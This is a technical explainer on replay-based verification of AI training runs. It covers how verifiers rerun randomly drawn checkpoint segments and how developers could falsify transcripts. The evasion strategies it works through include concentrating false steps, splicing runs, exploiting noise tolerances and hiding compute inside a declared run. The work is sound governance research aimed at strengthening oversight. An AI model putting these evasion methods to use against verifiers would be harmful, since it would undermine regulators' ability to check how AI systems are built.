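# How much of a training run a cheater must falsify to gain anything

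## How replay checks a declared training run

Replay-based verification checks a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer hands over a record of the training run, and another party reruns randomly chosen pieces of it on trusted hardware to see whether the results match. The method grew out of work on proving who owns a model. Since 2023, researchers have proposed using it to enforce rules on AI development, where a developer may want to lie about how much computation it used or which data it trained on. Whether a few reruns would expose such a lie depends mostly on how much of the record is false.

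### The record of a run

A neural network is, in effect, a long list of numbers called weights. At each training step, the software takes one batch of data, measures the model's error on it, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Many optimizers (the rules that turn an error measurement into a change of weights) also store information from earlier steps, so restarting a run partway through requires this optimizer state as well as the weights.

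During large runs, developers routinely save checkpoints from which training can restart. The steps between two neighboring checkpoints make up a segment. In the main experiment of *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which gives 18 segments. The developer declares the whole run in a training transcript, which contains the data in order of use, the settings, the code and the checkpoints.

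*OVIG* (2026), a recent replay scheme, treats a run as a chain of checkpoints in which the end of each segment is the start of the next. If every segment's declared data and settings produce its declared end checkpoint, the final model follows from the declared starting weights and data. A developer who trained on something else therefore normally has to declare at least one false segment, meaning one whose declared data and settings did not produce its declared end checkpoint. The developer could avoid this by lying about the starting weights or by declaring a second dataset that happens to lead to the same model, and both cases require checks other than replay.

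### Who would use it, and why not rerun everything

The case for checking rules this way goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which describes two kinds of verifier. One is a government overseeing companies inside its borders. The other is a state or international body checking that another country keeps to an agreement, as American inspectors did when they examined randomly chosen Russian missiles under the START treaties. The rules could concern total training compute, the kind of data used, or the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning. Shavit assumes that the developer is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Under that assumption, the verifier only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating.

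Repeating the whole training run would cost too much to be a routine check. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so would have to spend as much on compute for audits as all AI developers combined. Shavit lists three further obstacles. Developers won't want to reveal their data, weights and settings. Small random differences in hardware arithmetic make a rerun diverge from the original even when the developer has reported it truthfully. A perfect match also would not rule out that the developer had invented a second transcript that leads to the same weights.

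Rerunning only short segments avoids the compute needed to repeat the whole run. It also reduces drift, because each rerun starts from a declared checkpoint and noise can build up over only one segment. It does not by itself address secrecy or invented transcripts.

### Commit, draw, rerun, compare

The developer first commits to the transcript, before it knows which parts the verifier will examine. It usually does this by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the underlying file. In *SciCheck* (2026), for instance, the party that trains the model records each segment's starting weights and optimizer state, the batches used, and the final weights. After each full pass through the data, it combines the fingerprints of that pass's checkpoints into a hash tree and writes the top of the tree to a public ledger. The verifier can later use the tree to confirm that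 a single segment belongs to the committed record without seeing the rest.

The verifier randomly selects segments to check only after the developer has made the commitment. *SciCheck* takes its random numbers from something that does not exist until then, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, so the developer cannot prepare the right segments in advance. The developer then keeps the selected segments and may delete the others, which saves storage because a checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

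The verifier then replays the segment by loading the declared starting checkpoint, running the declared steps on the declared batches, and comparing the result with the declared end checkpoint. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the replayed and declared end checkpoints and divide it by how far the weights moved over the segment (an average of the declared and replayed movement). The segment passes if this ratio stays under a set tolerance.

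The original proposal, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), selected segments by size instead of at random. The verifier reran the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the reasoning that honest updates tend to be small and a forger's errors would show up best in the big ones. Later researchers found forgeries that got past it. A cheater can also use a fixed selection rule to predict which segments will go unexamined, which random draws prevent. Choi and colleagues combine targeted and random selection. Their verifier runs statistical tests on every segment, then reruns those that look suspicious and some chosen at random. With a sample of 1% of the data points, the tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the verifier similarly checks that all the records link up but replays only a sample of the updates.

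Replay tests what Choi and colleagues call faithfulness, whether the declared training produces the declared checkpoints. They also require uniqueness, meaning that the developer cannot find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same model. To secure uniqueness, they derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset and use the seed to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data scrambles that order, so a cheater can't design false data to fit a run that has already happened. This defense does not work for online reinforcement learning, where the model's own behavior generates the data during training.

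Writers on treaties have adopted this package with few changes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose rerunning training between randomly sampled, adjacent checkpoints, with extra constraints to exclude forgeries, as one component of a larger system that also measures how much chips compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which data center operators keep a registry of transcripts and a verifier reruns parts of them "with much less compute" than the original. To protect secrets, the reruns would take place in a data center that both sides trust, with no outside connection, and the verifier would learn only whether the declaration passed. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible within a year and the partial reruns as moderately feasible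 in one to five years. The trusted data center looks like the hard part because, as they note, a country's training code and weights could be as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons in a tense enough world.

### What k random draws can catch

Suppose a transcript has n segments and a fraction f of them are false. If the verifier draws one at random, the chance that it is true is 1 − f.

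If the verifier puts the segment back and draws again, the chance is the same each time, and the chance of k draws without a single false segment is (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − f)^k. A sensible verifier does not put segments back. After one true segment has gone, the remaining pool holds fewer true ones and just as many false ones, so each further miss becomes a little less likely. The general statement is therefore an upper limit:

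**chance that k draws contain no false segment ≤ (1 − f)^k**

If half of the segments are false, the cheater's chance of escaping detection in ten draws is at most 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. That limit rises to 35% if 10% of the segments are false. If 1% are false, it is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so ten reruns will usually find nothing.

Replay can seem to need very little compute because the formula does not depend on the number of segments. For a given f, ten draws put the same limit on the chance of missing every false segment whether the run has a thousand segments or a hundred thousand. In a run of a thousand equal segments, replaying ten takes 1% of the original training compute. The limit is rather loose for short runs. If one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 experiment were false, ten draws would miss it 44% of the time, compared with the formula's limit of 56%, but the verifier would have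 to rerun more than half of the training.

Replay assumes that the draws are unpredictable, which the commitment and the late randomness are meant to ensure. It also assumes that a false segment will fail when the verifier reruns it, which depends on the tolerance for hardware noise.

Shavit applies the same logic to a different kind of inspection, in which officials examine a random sample of a developer's chips for traces of a forbidden run. He calculates that inspectors would need about 24,300 chip inspections a year, among 100,000 chips, to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 operations) within 30 days. For a run 400 times larger, they would need only about 60 a year. The larger run must occupy many more chips in the same period, so inspectors sampling at random would find one correspondingly sooner.

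### The minimum useful fraction

The verifier chooses the number of reruns, k, but the chance of catching a cheater also depends on the fraction of the transcript falsified, f, which the cheater chooses. Ten reruns catch a cheater 99.9% of the time only if at least half of the transcript is false, and a cheater would have no reason to falsify that much if a hundredth were enough.

What matters, therefore, is the minimum useful fraction, which is the smallest fraction of segments a cheater can falsify and still benefit from a given cheat. Below it, the cheater risks being caught for no benefit, and the verifier has little reason to care. At or above it, the chance of escaping k reruns is at most (1 − f)^k, where f is that minimum. If a cheat requires falsifying half of the segments, a handful of reruns should deter anyone who minds being caught. If it requires only one segment in a thousand,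 ten reruns miss it 99% of the time, so random replay on that scale is almost no check. The minimum also depends on whether the cheater can pack the false steps into a few segments or has to spread them over the run.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check using much less compute than full retraining is almost certain to miss a transcript that differs from the truth in only a few data points. They therefore concentrate on lies that affect a substantial part of the data. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves open which kinds of cheating require falsifying that much.

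### Different rules, different cheaters

An appendix to Choi and colleagues' paper lists what a verifier might want to establish from a transcript and what a cheater would want in each case.

| What the verifier checks | What the cheater wants | What the test must detect |
|---|---|---|
| No training on a disallowed kind of data | To claim that the model lacks some ability and so avoid scrutiny | Undeclared data of another kind, in a stated proportion to the declared data |
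| Total training below a limit | To underreport training and avoid oversight | Training on more than a stated multiple of the declared data |
| No start from an earlier model's weights | To hide earlier data or compute, or to copy someone else's work | Starting weights other than the prescribed ones |
| No backdoor | To hide capabilities or keep unauthorized access to systems | The backdoor itself, through audits of code or data |
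| At least a required amount of training | To save compute, or to skip data that the rules require | Training on less than a stated fraction of the declared data |
| No training on a particular item | To use copyrighted or uncurated material | That one item |

These aims differ greatly in scale. In the table, underreported training is a violation only when the true amount exceeds the declared amount by some factor. A copyrighted text may be a single item among billions. The table gives no quantity for a backdoor, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations.

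In a hidden head start, a developer begins from an earlier model's weights and passes them off as a fresh start. If the developer then trains honestly, every segment will pass replay and the false fraction will be zero. Verifiers can catch this by requiring the starting weights to come from a prescribed random seed, but the formula doesn't account for that requirement.

### Saving work and paying extra

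The table also mixes two kinds of cheater with opposite incentives. Jia and colleagues address ownership disputes, in which someone with a stolen model claims to have trained it, and hired workers who return results they never computed. Both the thief and the worker want credit for work they didn't do. The 2021 paper therefore defines a dishonest forgery as one that takes less computation than the original training, and its security goal is for forging to take at least as much computation as honest training.

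The more work this cheater saves, the more likely he is to be caught. Someone has to compute every true segment in full, so a worker who falsifies 1% of equal-sized segments saves about 1% of the work. He will probably escape ten random draws, but he gains almost nothing. To save a lot of work, he must falsify a large fraction of the segments, which random replay is good at detecting.

A rule-breaker, by contrast, has carried out a real training run, knows the true transcript, and wants to pass off another one. Shavit allows that such a developer might pay double the cost of the run to avoid detection, and Choi and colleagues aim for the stricter standard of resisting anyone with a feasible amount of computing power. Since the benefit doesn't come from saving computation, it need not grow with the fraction of the run that is falsified. Depending on its aim, the developer might be able to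 train nearly all of the run as declared and get what it wants from the rest, so the minimum useful fraction has to be worked out separately for each aim.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could narrow the gap. If inspectors can account for nearly all the computation that a country's chips perform, a cheater has no large reserve of hidden computation for building a forgery, and the problem becomes closer to the one that Jia and colleagues posed. This would help against forgeries that take a lot of computation, but it would help less against a developer who swaps the data in a few segments for other data of the same size, since that takes no extra computation.

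## Why the same cheat can touch one segment or all of them

The minimum useful fraction is based on the number of false segments, but a developer planning to cheat would more naturally think in documents, tokens or training steps. The same amount of undeclared training can make more or fewer segments false, depending on where in the run it falls.

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The deviating share is the proportion of data or compute that differs from the declaration. The false fraction, f, is the proportion of segments that contain any such difference. The size of the deviation within a segment, compared with the tolerance, determines whether that segment fails if the verifier draws it.

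Suppose a developer slips five undeclared documents into every batch of 1,000. The deviating share is only 0.5%, but every segment is false by a small amount. If the developer instead trains one segment in every hundred entirely on undeclared data, the deviating share doubles to 1% while the false fraction drops from 100% to 1%, and each false segment is false by a large amount.

### A hundred altered steps

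In this example, a run has 10,000 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 100 segments. The developer departs from the declaration in 100 steps, so 1% of the steps deviate however they are arranged. The verifier makes 29 draws, the number *SciCheck* calculates for a 95% chance of catching a run in which a tenth of the segments are false.

| Where the 100 altered steps fall | False segments | Chance that 29 draws include a false one |
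|---|---|---|
| Together, filling one segment exactly | 1 | 29% |
| Together, but running across a checkpoint | 2 | 50% |
| Scattered at random | about 63 | almost 100% |
| One in every segment | 100 | 100% |

If the cheater scatters the altered steps at random, a given segment has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of them, so about 63 segments contain at least one. The chance that 29 draws miss all 63 is less than one in a trillion. More generally, if each segment has L steps, altering a share a of the steps makes the false fraction f at least a and at most L × a (or 100%, if that is smaller), so in this example the arrangement alone can change f a hundredfold.

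The verifier can improve its chance of catching a cheat confined to one place by requiring shorter segments. With a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100, replaying the same 2,900 steps lets it check 290 segments drawn from 1,000. The block of 100 altered steps now fills ten segments, and the chance of catching it rises from 29% to 97%. However, the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints, and a cheat that needs only ten altered steps would still escape 71% of the time.

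The number of segments a cheat touches also depends on how the verifier replays training. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an audit for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a smaller dataset. The auditor picks single steps at random, but to check one it has to load the last checkpoint and rerun everything up to that step. An altered step therefore also disrupts the checks of later steps that share its checkpoint. With five altered steps in a run of 200 and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random draws have a 23% chance of picking an altered step directly and a 55% chance of replaying at least one.

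The minimum for each cheat must therefore be measured in segments, the units the verifier replays, rather than in documents or steps. If the benefit depends only on the total amount of undeclared training, a cheater does best to pack it into as few segments as possible. This no longer holds if packing weakens the effect, if the rules fix the order of the data, or if the packed segments stand out in some other check.

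### Runs with part of the training missing

*SciCheck* tests the draw formula directly on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a basic classifier, an image classifier and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. A simulated trainer stopped 10%, 30% or 50% short of the declared end and filled the rest of the record with copies of the last genuine checkpoint. The verifier then drew ten segments of 50 steps from each run.

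| Share of the run never computed | Most that should pass, by the formula | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Each range covers the three kinds of network, with 45 runs per kind at each level. The 49% comes from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, none of the ten draws landed on a missing segment. The exact chance of that was 30% per run, so 45 independent runs would include 21 or more such runs only about 1% of the time. But the experiment had nine combinations of network and level, so one odd result is not very surprising, and this one looks more like bad luck in the draws than a weakness in replay.

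The same experiment shows why the share of a run that is falsified is a poor guide to whether the cheat will be caught. In another attack, the trainer corrupted 10% of the training examples, for instance by giving them wrong labels. Those examples were spread through the whole run, so every segment was false, every segment drawn for checking failed, and no run passed. A cheat that also affected 10% of the run, but was confined to the end, passed between a third and a half of the time.

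*SciCheck* also tested whether a verifier could skip replay and check only the statistics that the trainer reports for each step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, the three anomaly detectors it tried rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The fabricated records reused statistics from genuine training, so they contained nothing unusual to detect. By contrast, one of the detectors rated mislabeled runs of the basic classifier as more suspicious than honest ones 98% of the time.

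These networks are thousands of times smaller than current language models, and the experiment covers one way of fabricating a run, with three random seeds and one dataset per kind of network. *SciCheck* as designed reveals its draws one pass through the data at a time, before the trainer has committed the whole run, so a trainer who had seen all ten would know that the rest would not be checked. The paper suggests, as one remedy, deciding separately whether to check each segment, so that earlier draws give no information about later ones.

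### Whether a concentrated change shows elsewhere

Choi and colleagues tested whether a change confined to one segment would be visible without replaying the whole run. They added undeclared data to one of the 18 segments in their GPT-2 run, either 50% more web text or enough code from GitHub to increase the data by 5%. Their test of whether the model had memorized the declared data did not detect the addition, because the model had indeed trained on the declared data. But the weights moved further than usual over that segment, so a verifier who plotted the movement between checkpoints would see a spike and know which segment to replay. Replaying it exposed the addition in both cases.

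The spike comes from the extra training. If undeclared data replaces declared data, the weights don't have to move further than usual, and the verifier has to look for the missing data instead. Choi and colleagues' test for this estimates the largest share of a segment's declared data that the trainer could have skipped. It consistently separated honest segments from ones with even small omissions. They concede that an attacker who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would still get past their defenses.

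Xia and colleagues use the trainer's reports to decide where to look. This is less risky than the *SciCheck* result suggests, because the trainer has to commit to the reported losses and update sizes in advance, and the auditor recomputes them in every stretch it replays. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the trainer reported an update of size zero at one step. The random audit happened to cover that step, and the auditor found an update of about 0.085 and rejected the run.

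The reported figures helped locate one kind of cheating but not another. Xia and colleagues altered five steps in each of six 200-step runs, then ranked all the steps by how unusual their reported figures were. The most unusual 15% included 9 of the 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate (the setting that controls how large each update is), but only 1 of the 15 steps with a skipped update. Favoring unusual steps cut the number of draws needed for a 90% chance of hitting a learning-rate change from 74 to 19. For skipped updates, it raised the number to 92 in two of the three runs. A verifier therefore cannot assume that cheating concentrated in a few steps will show up in the reported figures, and still needs to draw steps at random from the whole run.

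### When a false segment passes

One fabricated run passed *SciCheck*'s test even though the verifier had drawn a partly false segment. The trainer had stopped after 35 of the segment's 50 steps. The replay differed visibly from the declared end checkpoint but stayed within the tolerance.

Written out, with W₀ and W₁ for the declared weights at the start and end of a segment and Ŵ₁ for the replayed end weights, the ratio that Choi and colleagues compare with the tolerance is

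**replay error = ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)**

where the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. Dividing by the average movement makes segments comparable, since weights move a long way early in training and less later. An exact match gives 0. The largest possible value is 2, which occurs when, for instance, the declared weights do not move at all.

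*SciCheck* divides by the replayed movement alone, so a segment that the trainer never computed scores 1. The partly genuine segment, which left out 30% of the steps, scored 0.58 rather than 0.30 because successive updates partly cancel, so distance grows more slowly than the number of steps. A pure random walk would give 0.55.

The tolerance in that run was 0.65. *SciCheck* sets it by replaying segments of the verifier's own honest run and multiplying the largest error by ten. Some operations in its image classifier can give different results each time they run on a graphics processor (GPU), so the honest errors were large and the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Even at 0.84, a segment with nothing in it still fails, but one with a smaller change may pass.

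This adds a term to the draw formula. Let p be the share of false segments whose error exceeds the tolerance. Only those can expose the cheater, so

**chance that k draws expose nothing ≤ (1 − f × p)^k**

Extra draws make up for a small f but not for a p of zero, because the cheater's chance of escaping detection then stays at 1 even if the verifier replays the entire run. The cheater must therefore choose between packing the changes together, which lowers f, and spreading them thinly, which raises f but may lower p.

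A precise check can catch a cheat even when it is spread thinly across the run. *OVIG* tested small departures from the declared training, such as using nine of the ten parts of each batch or changing a single word fragment in a language model's input, and its check rejected all of them. When the check replayed one step at a time, even the single changed fragment produced differences averaging about 700 times the allowed level. Hardware noise over one step is so small that almost any real change in the data stands out.

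Verifiers cannot set the tolerance close to zero, because honest developers would fail too. With *OVIG*'s limits set at the level of its calibration runs, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed. If honest segments fail independently at that rate, 25 draws would reject an honest run about 10% of the time. *OVIG* therefore triples the limits. The chance of rejecting an honest run rises with the number of draws, so a verifier that samples more segments needs a looser tolerance.

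### Longer segments need looser checks

Hardware noise builds up over a segment, so the tolerance has to grow with segment length. But longer segments save storage. For a run of a million steps, *OVIG* estimates that the trainer would have to keep 90.6 tebibytes of evidence with a checkpoint at every step, but only 46.5 gibibytes with one every 2,000 steps.

How much this weakens security depends on what the verifier compares. *OVIG* tested two checks against a simulated trainer who tries to change 100 chosen predictions and steers the updates toward that goal as strongly as the check allows. One check measures the distance between replayed and declared weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, and accepts any distance up to the largest found in honest reruns.

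*OVIG*'s own check compares gradients, the lists of weight adjustments that would reduce the model's error. The verifier computes one gradient from the replayed end weights and one from the declared end weights, using the same batch of data. It then compares the two entry by entry and applies a separate limit at each of 23 percentile levels, so that large errors in a few weights are not averaged away.

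The table gives the share of the chosen predictions that the trainer changed. Qwen3-4B is a language model with 4 billion parameters, BERT-large is an older text model, and ResNet-152 is an image classifier.

| Steps per segment | Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | Weight distance, BERT-large | Weight distance, ResNet-152 | Gradient check, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
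| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

As segments got longer, the weight-distance check on the language model went from stopping every attempt to stopping none. With 2,000-step segments, the trainer could have changed all of the chosen predictions in segments that passed replay, so replaying every segment would not have helped. The check did badly on the image classifier even with one-step segments, so long segments are not the only cause.

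Part of the explanation is that a distance measures how far the weights have shifted but not in which direction, so a cheater can use the whole allowance for noise to push in the one direction that matters. For a small shift δ, the gradient changes by approximately H × δ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A shift of length r along a direction with curvature c changes the gradient by r × |c|. Two shifts of the same length can therefore produce very different results in the gradient check, which gives more weight to shifts that matter more to the declared task.

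By the same reasoning, a shift in a direction where the loss on the declared data is nearly flat would be barely detectable. *OVIG* claims to catch only deviations that show up in the gradient, and it excludes attacks on the optimizer's stored state. The 0% column is good evidence about the attack tested, but much weaker evidence about changes designed not to affect the declared task.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The model had only just got the 100 predictions right, which made them easy targets, so the 100% success rate does not mean that the trainer could have made the model do anything. *OVIG*'s designers also built the weight-distance check that their method beat, and *OVIG* describes the exercise as a comparison of methods, not a reproduction of complete systems. The main setup for the 4-billion-parameter model trains only about 25 million of its weights. The limits for passing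 a segment were set by measurement, so they may not carry over to a very different training run. When limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset were applied to a general instruction dataset, 1.1% of honest segments failed even with the limits tripled.

### Replay with no tolerance

The alternative is to remove the noise. It arises mainly because a computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The order varies between chips. If the developer fixes it, a verifier can demand an exact match.

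The newest measurements on larger models suggest that this works. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the replay error was exactly zero every time. They needed the same type of GPU and the same software for training and replay. Fixing the order and keeping the records made training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion parameters, with a larger slowdown for longer texts. Each run lasted only 300 steps and trained a small set of added weights, with the original model frozen.

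In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full training run by training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch for 80,957 steps. They used operations that give the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, so anyone can rerun a step on a single machine and compare it exactly with the published record. The overhead was much higher than in *ReplayAudit*, because training ran about five times slower than it would have with standard optimized software. A developer spending billions on compute would presumably refuse to accept that slowdown.

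Leaving training unchanged and having the verifier imitate the original chip's rounding may add less overhead. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces GPU matrix multiplication exactly on an ordinary processor if the verifier knows which GPU did the work. It succeeded in every test on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but a full replay would need the other operations to match as well. *Hawkeye* also warns against assuming that hardware differences are too small to matter, since nobody has shown that this holds against a trainer who exploits them.

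Exact replay sets p to 1, so every false segment fails when the verifier draws it, but f stays the same. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides their run into about 810 segments. If one segment were false, ten random draws would find it only 1.2% of the time. They propose that many independent auditors check individual steps until together they have covered the whole run, which takes at least as much computation as training the model again.

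## Hiding compute

A developer can lie about compute by overstating or understating a training run. It overstates a run if it declares that its chips spent months training model A when they spent part of that time secretly training model B. It understates a run if it presents a model as the product of less training than it received. Overstating requires falsifying segments in proportion to the compute hidden, while understating may require only one false segment, however much compute is involved, unless other checks prevent it.

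### Overstating one run to cover another

A developer has a reason to overstate a run only if somebody counts the developer's chip-hours, because otherwise it could train B and not mention it. Baker and colleagues call such counting "compute accounting". The verifier estimates how much work the chips in a data center did, for instance from their power draw, and checks that the declared runs explain nearly all of it. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. To hide B from this check, a developer has to attribute B's chip-hours to something else, and a large run already under way is the natural choice.

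Let D be the number of operations in the declared run and H the number the developer wants for B. Producing a false segment may itself take some computation, so let c be its cost as a share of an honest segment's cost. Each false segment then frees a share 1 − c of its declared compute. Falsifying a fraction f of the run frees f × D × (1 − c) operations, and setting that equal to H gives

**f = H ÷ (D × (1 − c))**

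Like the hired worker who returns results he never computed, the rule-breaker therefore gains more the more he falsifies. How much he must falsify depends on B. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives legal thresholds and the training compute of several well-known models, which serve as reference points. The table assumes that false segments require no resources to make (c = 0). The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are outside estimates.

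| Size of the hidden run | Operations | False fraction if D = 5 × 10^26 | Most often that ten draws miss it | False fraction if D = 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.7% | 94% | 0.07% |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 2% | 82% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4% | 65% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 13% | 24% | 1.3% |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 20% | 11% | 2% |
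| Half of the smaller declared run | 2.5 × 10^26 | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

Hiding compute therefore takes many false steps, as is commonly claimed, only when the hidden run is large compared with the declared one. Ten draws will almost certainly catch a developer who diverts half of its declared run, but will probably miss one who hides the training of a GPT-4-sized model inside a much larger declared run.

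The last column shows that a hidden run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger declared run. A hidden run of 10^25 operations takes 2% of a declared run of 5 × 10^26, but only 0.2% of one ten times as large. A developer that spreads the false work over ten declared runs of 5 × 10^26 each also needs to falsify only 0.2% of all the segments.

Both effects help the cheater only if the verifier keeps its number of draws fixed. Ten draws from a single run miss the hidden 10^25 about 82% of the time, as do a hundred draws spread over ten such runs. A verifier that scales its draws with the total declared compute therefore has about the same chance of finding the hidden compute as the fleet grows.

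### What a false segment costs

The other way to raise f is to make false segments take more compute to produce. If a false segment takes half as much compute as an honest one, a cheater must falsify 4% of the segments in the smaller run, instead of 2%, to hide 10^25 operations. If it takes as much compute as an honest one, overstating frees no compute.

Inventing checkpoints takes less compute than any other way of falsifying a segment. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2 by training normally up to the fifth checkpoint, then filling in the later ones with blends of that checkpoint and a final model. They could make the loss on held-out text, the usual measure of progress, follow a normal-looking curve, but the invented checkpoints failed a test of whether the model had memorized its declared data.

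That test relies on a language model being slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than comparable text it has never seen. For a piece of text d and a given checkpoint, Choi and colleagues define

**memorization of d = average loss on held-out text − loss on d**

The loss measures the model's error, so the result is positive when the model predicts d better than unfamiliar text. In an honest GPT-2 run, memorization of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint saved right after it and then slowly faded. Scoring the same checkpoints against data in a different order removed the pattern, so the effect depends on the actual training order. Invented checkpoints have no such peak, because no model trained on the data between them. A 1% sample of the data is enough to show this.

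The effect was clearer in larger models. Choi and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of language models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. In the 70-million-parameter model, the peaks had become hard to see by the last 18 checkpoints, when the learning rate was low, but in the billion-parameter model they were still clear at the end of training. This is encouraging for checks on frontier models, although a billion parameters is still small.

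A more careful cheater might train on some of each segment's declared data and skip the rest. Choi and colleagues' test for skipped data puts an upper limit on the share omitted. It works in three steps:

- For each piece of held-out text, the verifier measures how much its memorization changed over the segment, and notes the value below which the lowest tenth falls.
- It then finds the share of the segment's declared data that also falls below that value. Data the model really trained on should rarely do so, because its memorization jumped.
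- It divides that share by one tenth.

Skipped data behaves like held-out text, so about a tenth of it lands in the low group. If the developer skipped a share κ of the data, and a share a of the data it did use lands there anyway, the verifier will find

**share in the low group = (1 − κ) × a + κ × 0.1 ≥ κ × 0.1**

Dividing by 0.1 therefore gives a number at least as large as κ. For honest 5,000-step segments of the billion-parameter Pythia's training, this ratio was about 0.05. From that baseline, skipping 5% of the data would raise it to about 0.10, and skipping half to about 0.53.

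Choi and colleagues simulated omissions of 5%, 50% and 95% on GPT-2, each with 20 random seeds. The limit was tight for the honest segments. It was also reasonably tight for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the 70-million-parameter one. The ratio is only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't prove that anyone skipped data. The verifier uses it to decide which segments to replay.

This test can greatly increase the number of segments a developer must falsify to hide compute by overstating. Suppose the verifier replays every segment whose ratio exceeds 0.1. A false segment can then omit at most a tenth of its data without being replayed, so it takes at least 90% as much compute as an honest one. To hide 10^25 operations in a run of 5 × 10^26, the developer must now falsify 20% of the segments instead of 2%. Even if it falsified every segment, it could hide no more than 5 × 10^25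 operations.

Those figures hold only if a cheater cannot make a model appear to have memorized data using much less compute than training on that data would take. Choi and colleagues offer their tests as unproven heuristics, and they expect other researchers to try to defeat them. They also note that models trained many times on a small dataset, as image models often are, may need a different version of the test.

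A verifier could also look for B itself. In Shavit's proposal, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to supply a transcript that accounts for every fingerprint. At the full theoretical speed of NVIDIA's H100, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 116,000 chip-days. If each chip recorded one fingerprint every ten days, as Shavit assumes in his calculations, B would leave about 11,600 fingerprints, none of which would match A's transcript. This check would be far more sensitive to a small hidden run than ten random replays, but it needs chips with built-in secure logging, which many chips already sold do not have.

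### Understating a run

A developer that overstates a run does less training than it declares, so each false segment can free at most the compute declared for that segment. When a developer understates a run, the declared compute sets no such limit, because the developer could add a large amount of training between two declared checkpoints.

Let r be the extra compute as a multiple of the declared total, and let m be the most extra training that one false segment can hold, as a multiple of its declared compute. With n equal segments, each declares D ÷ n operations. A fraction f of false segments can hold at most f × n × m × D ÷ n extra operations, or f × m × D. That has to cover r × D, so

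**f ≥ r ÷ m**

To double a model's training (r = 1), a developer must falsify every segment if m is 1, a tenth of them if m is 10, and only one if m has no limit. Replay alone does not limit m, because it only shows whether a segment is false, and a segment that hides a month of undeclared training is no more likely to be sampled than one that hides an hour.

Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case by simulating a transcript that followed one GPT-2 run up to its ninth checkpoint, then switched to a later stage of another. The second run could have included any amount of undeclared training before the switch. Only the segment across the join was false, because every other segment followed from the checkpoint before it. In a transcript of a thousand segments, ten random draws would find that segment 1% of the time. Baker and colleagues conclude that random sampling is unlikely to catch joined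 runs and that the verifier needs to check every segment instead, using tests that take little compute.

Two such tests exposed the join in the GPT-2 experiment. The weights changed much more over the false segment than over neighboring segments, because the two runs had ended with different weights. The later checkpoints also showed no memorization of the data declared before the join, whereas in an honest run memorization of old data fades gradually.

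The weight jump is probably the more reliable sign, since the memory test cannot find undeclared data and the faint long-term traces it looks for may be hard to detect in large runs. The GPT-2 run covered only 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments), and Choi and colleagues used all of the data for their plot of the join. Rahman estimates that the largest runs he models would need tens of trillions of tokens. It is not known whether a model still shows a measurable trace of text it saw that much earlier in training.

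The verifier can also use weight changes to limit m. If training updates behaved like a random walk, the distance the weights move would grow with the square root of the number of steps. In a segment with m times its declared compute in extra training, the weights would then move √(1 + m) times as far as they should, which is about 1.4 times for m = 1 and 3.3 times for m = 10. If the verifier replays every segment whose weights move more than twice as far as those in neighboring segments, a cheater must keep m at or below 3 to avoid a replay. Doubling the whole run's compute would then require hiding training in at least a third of the segments, and ten random draws would miss all of those less than 2% of the time.

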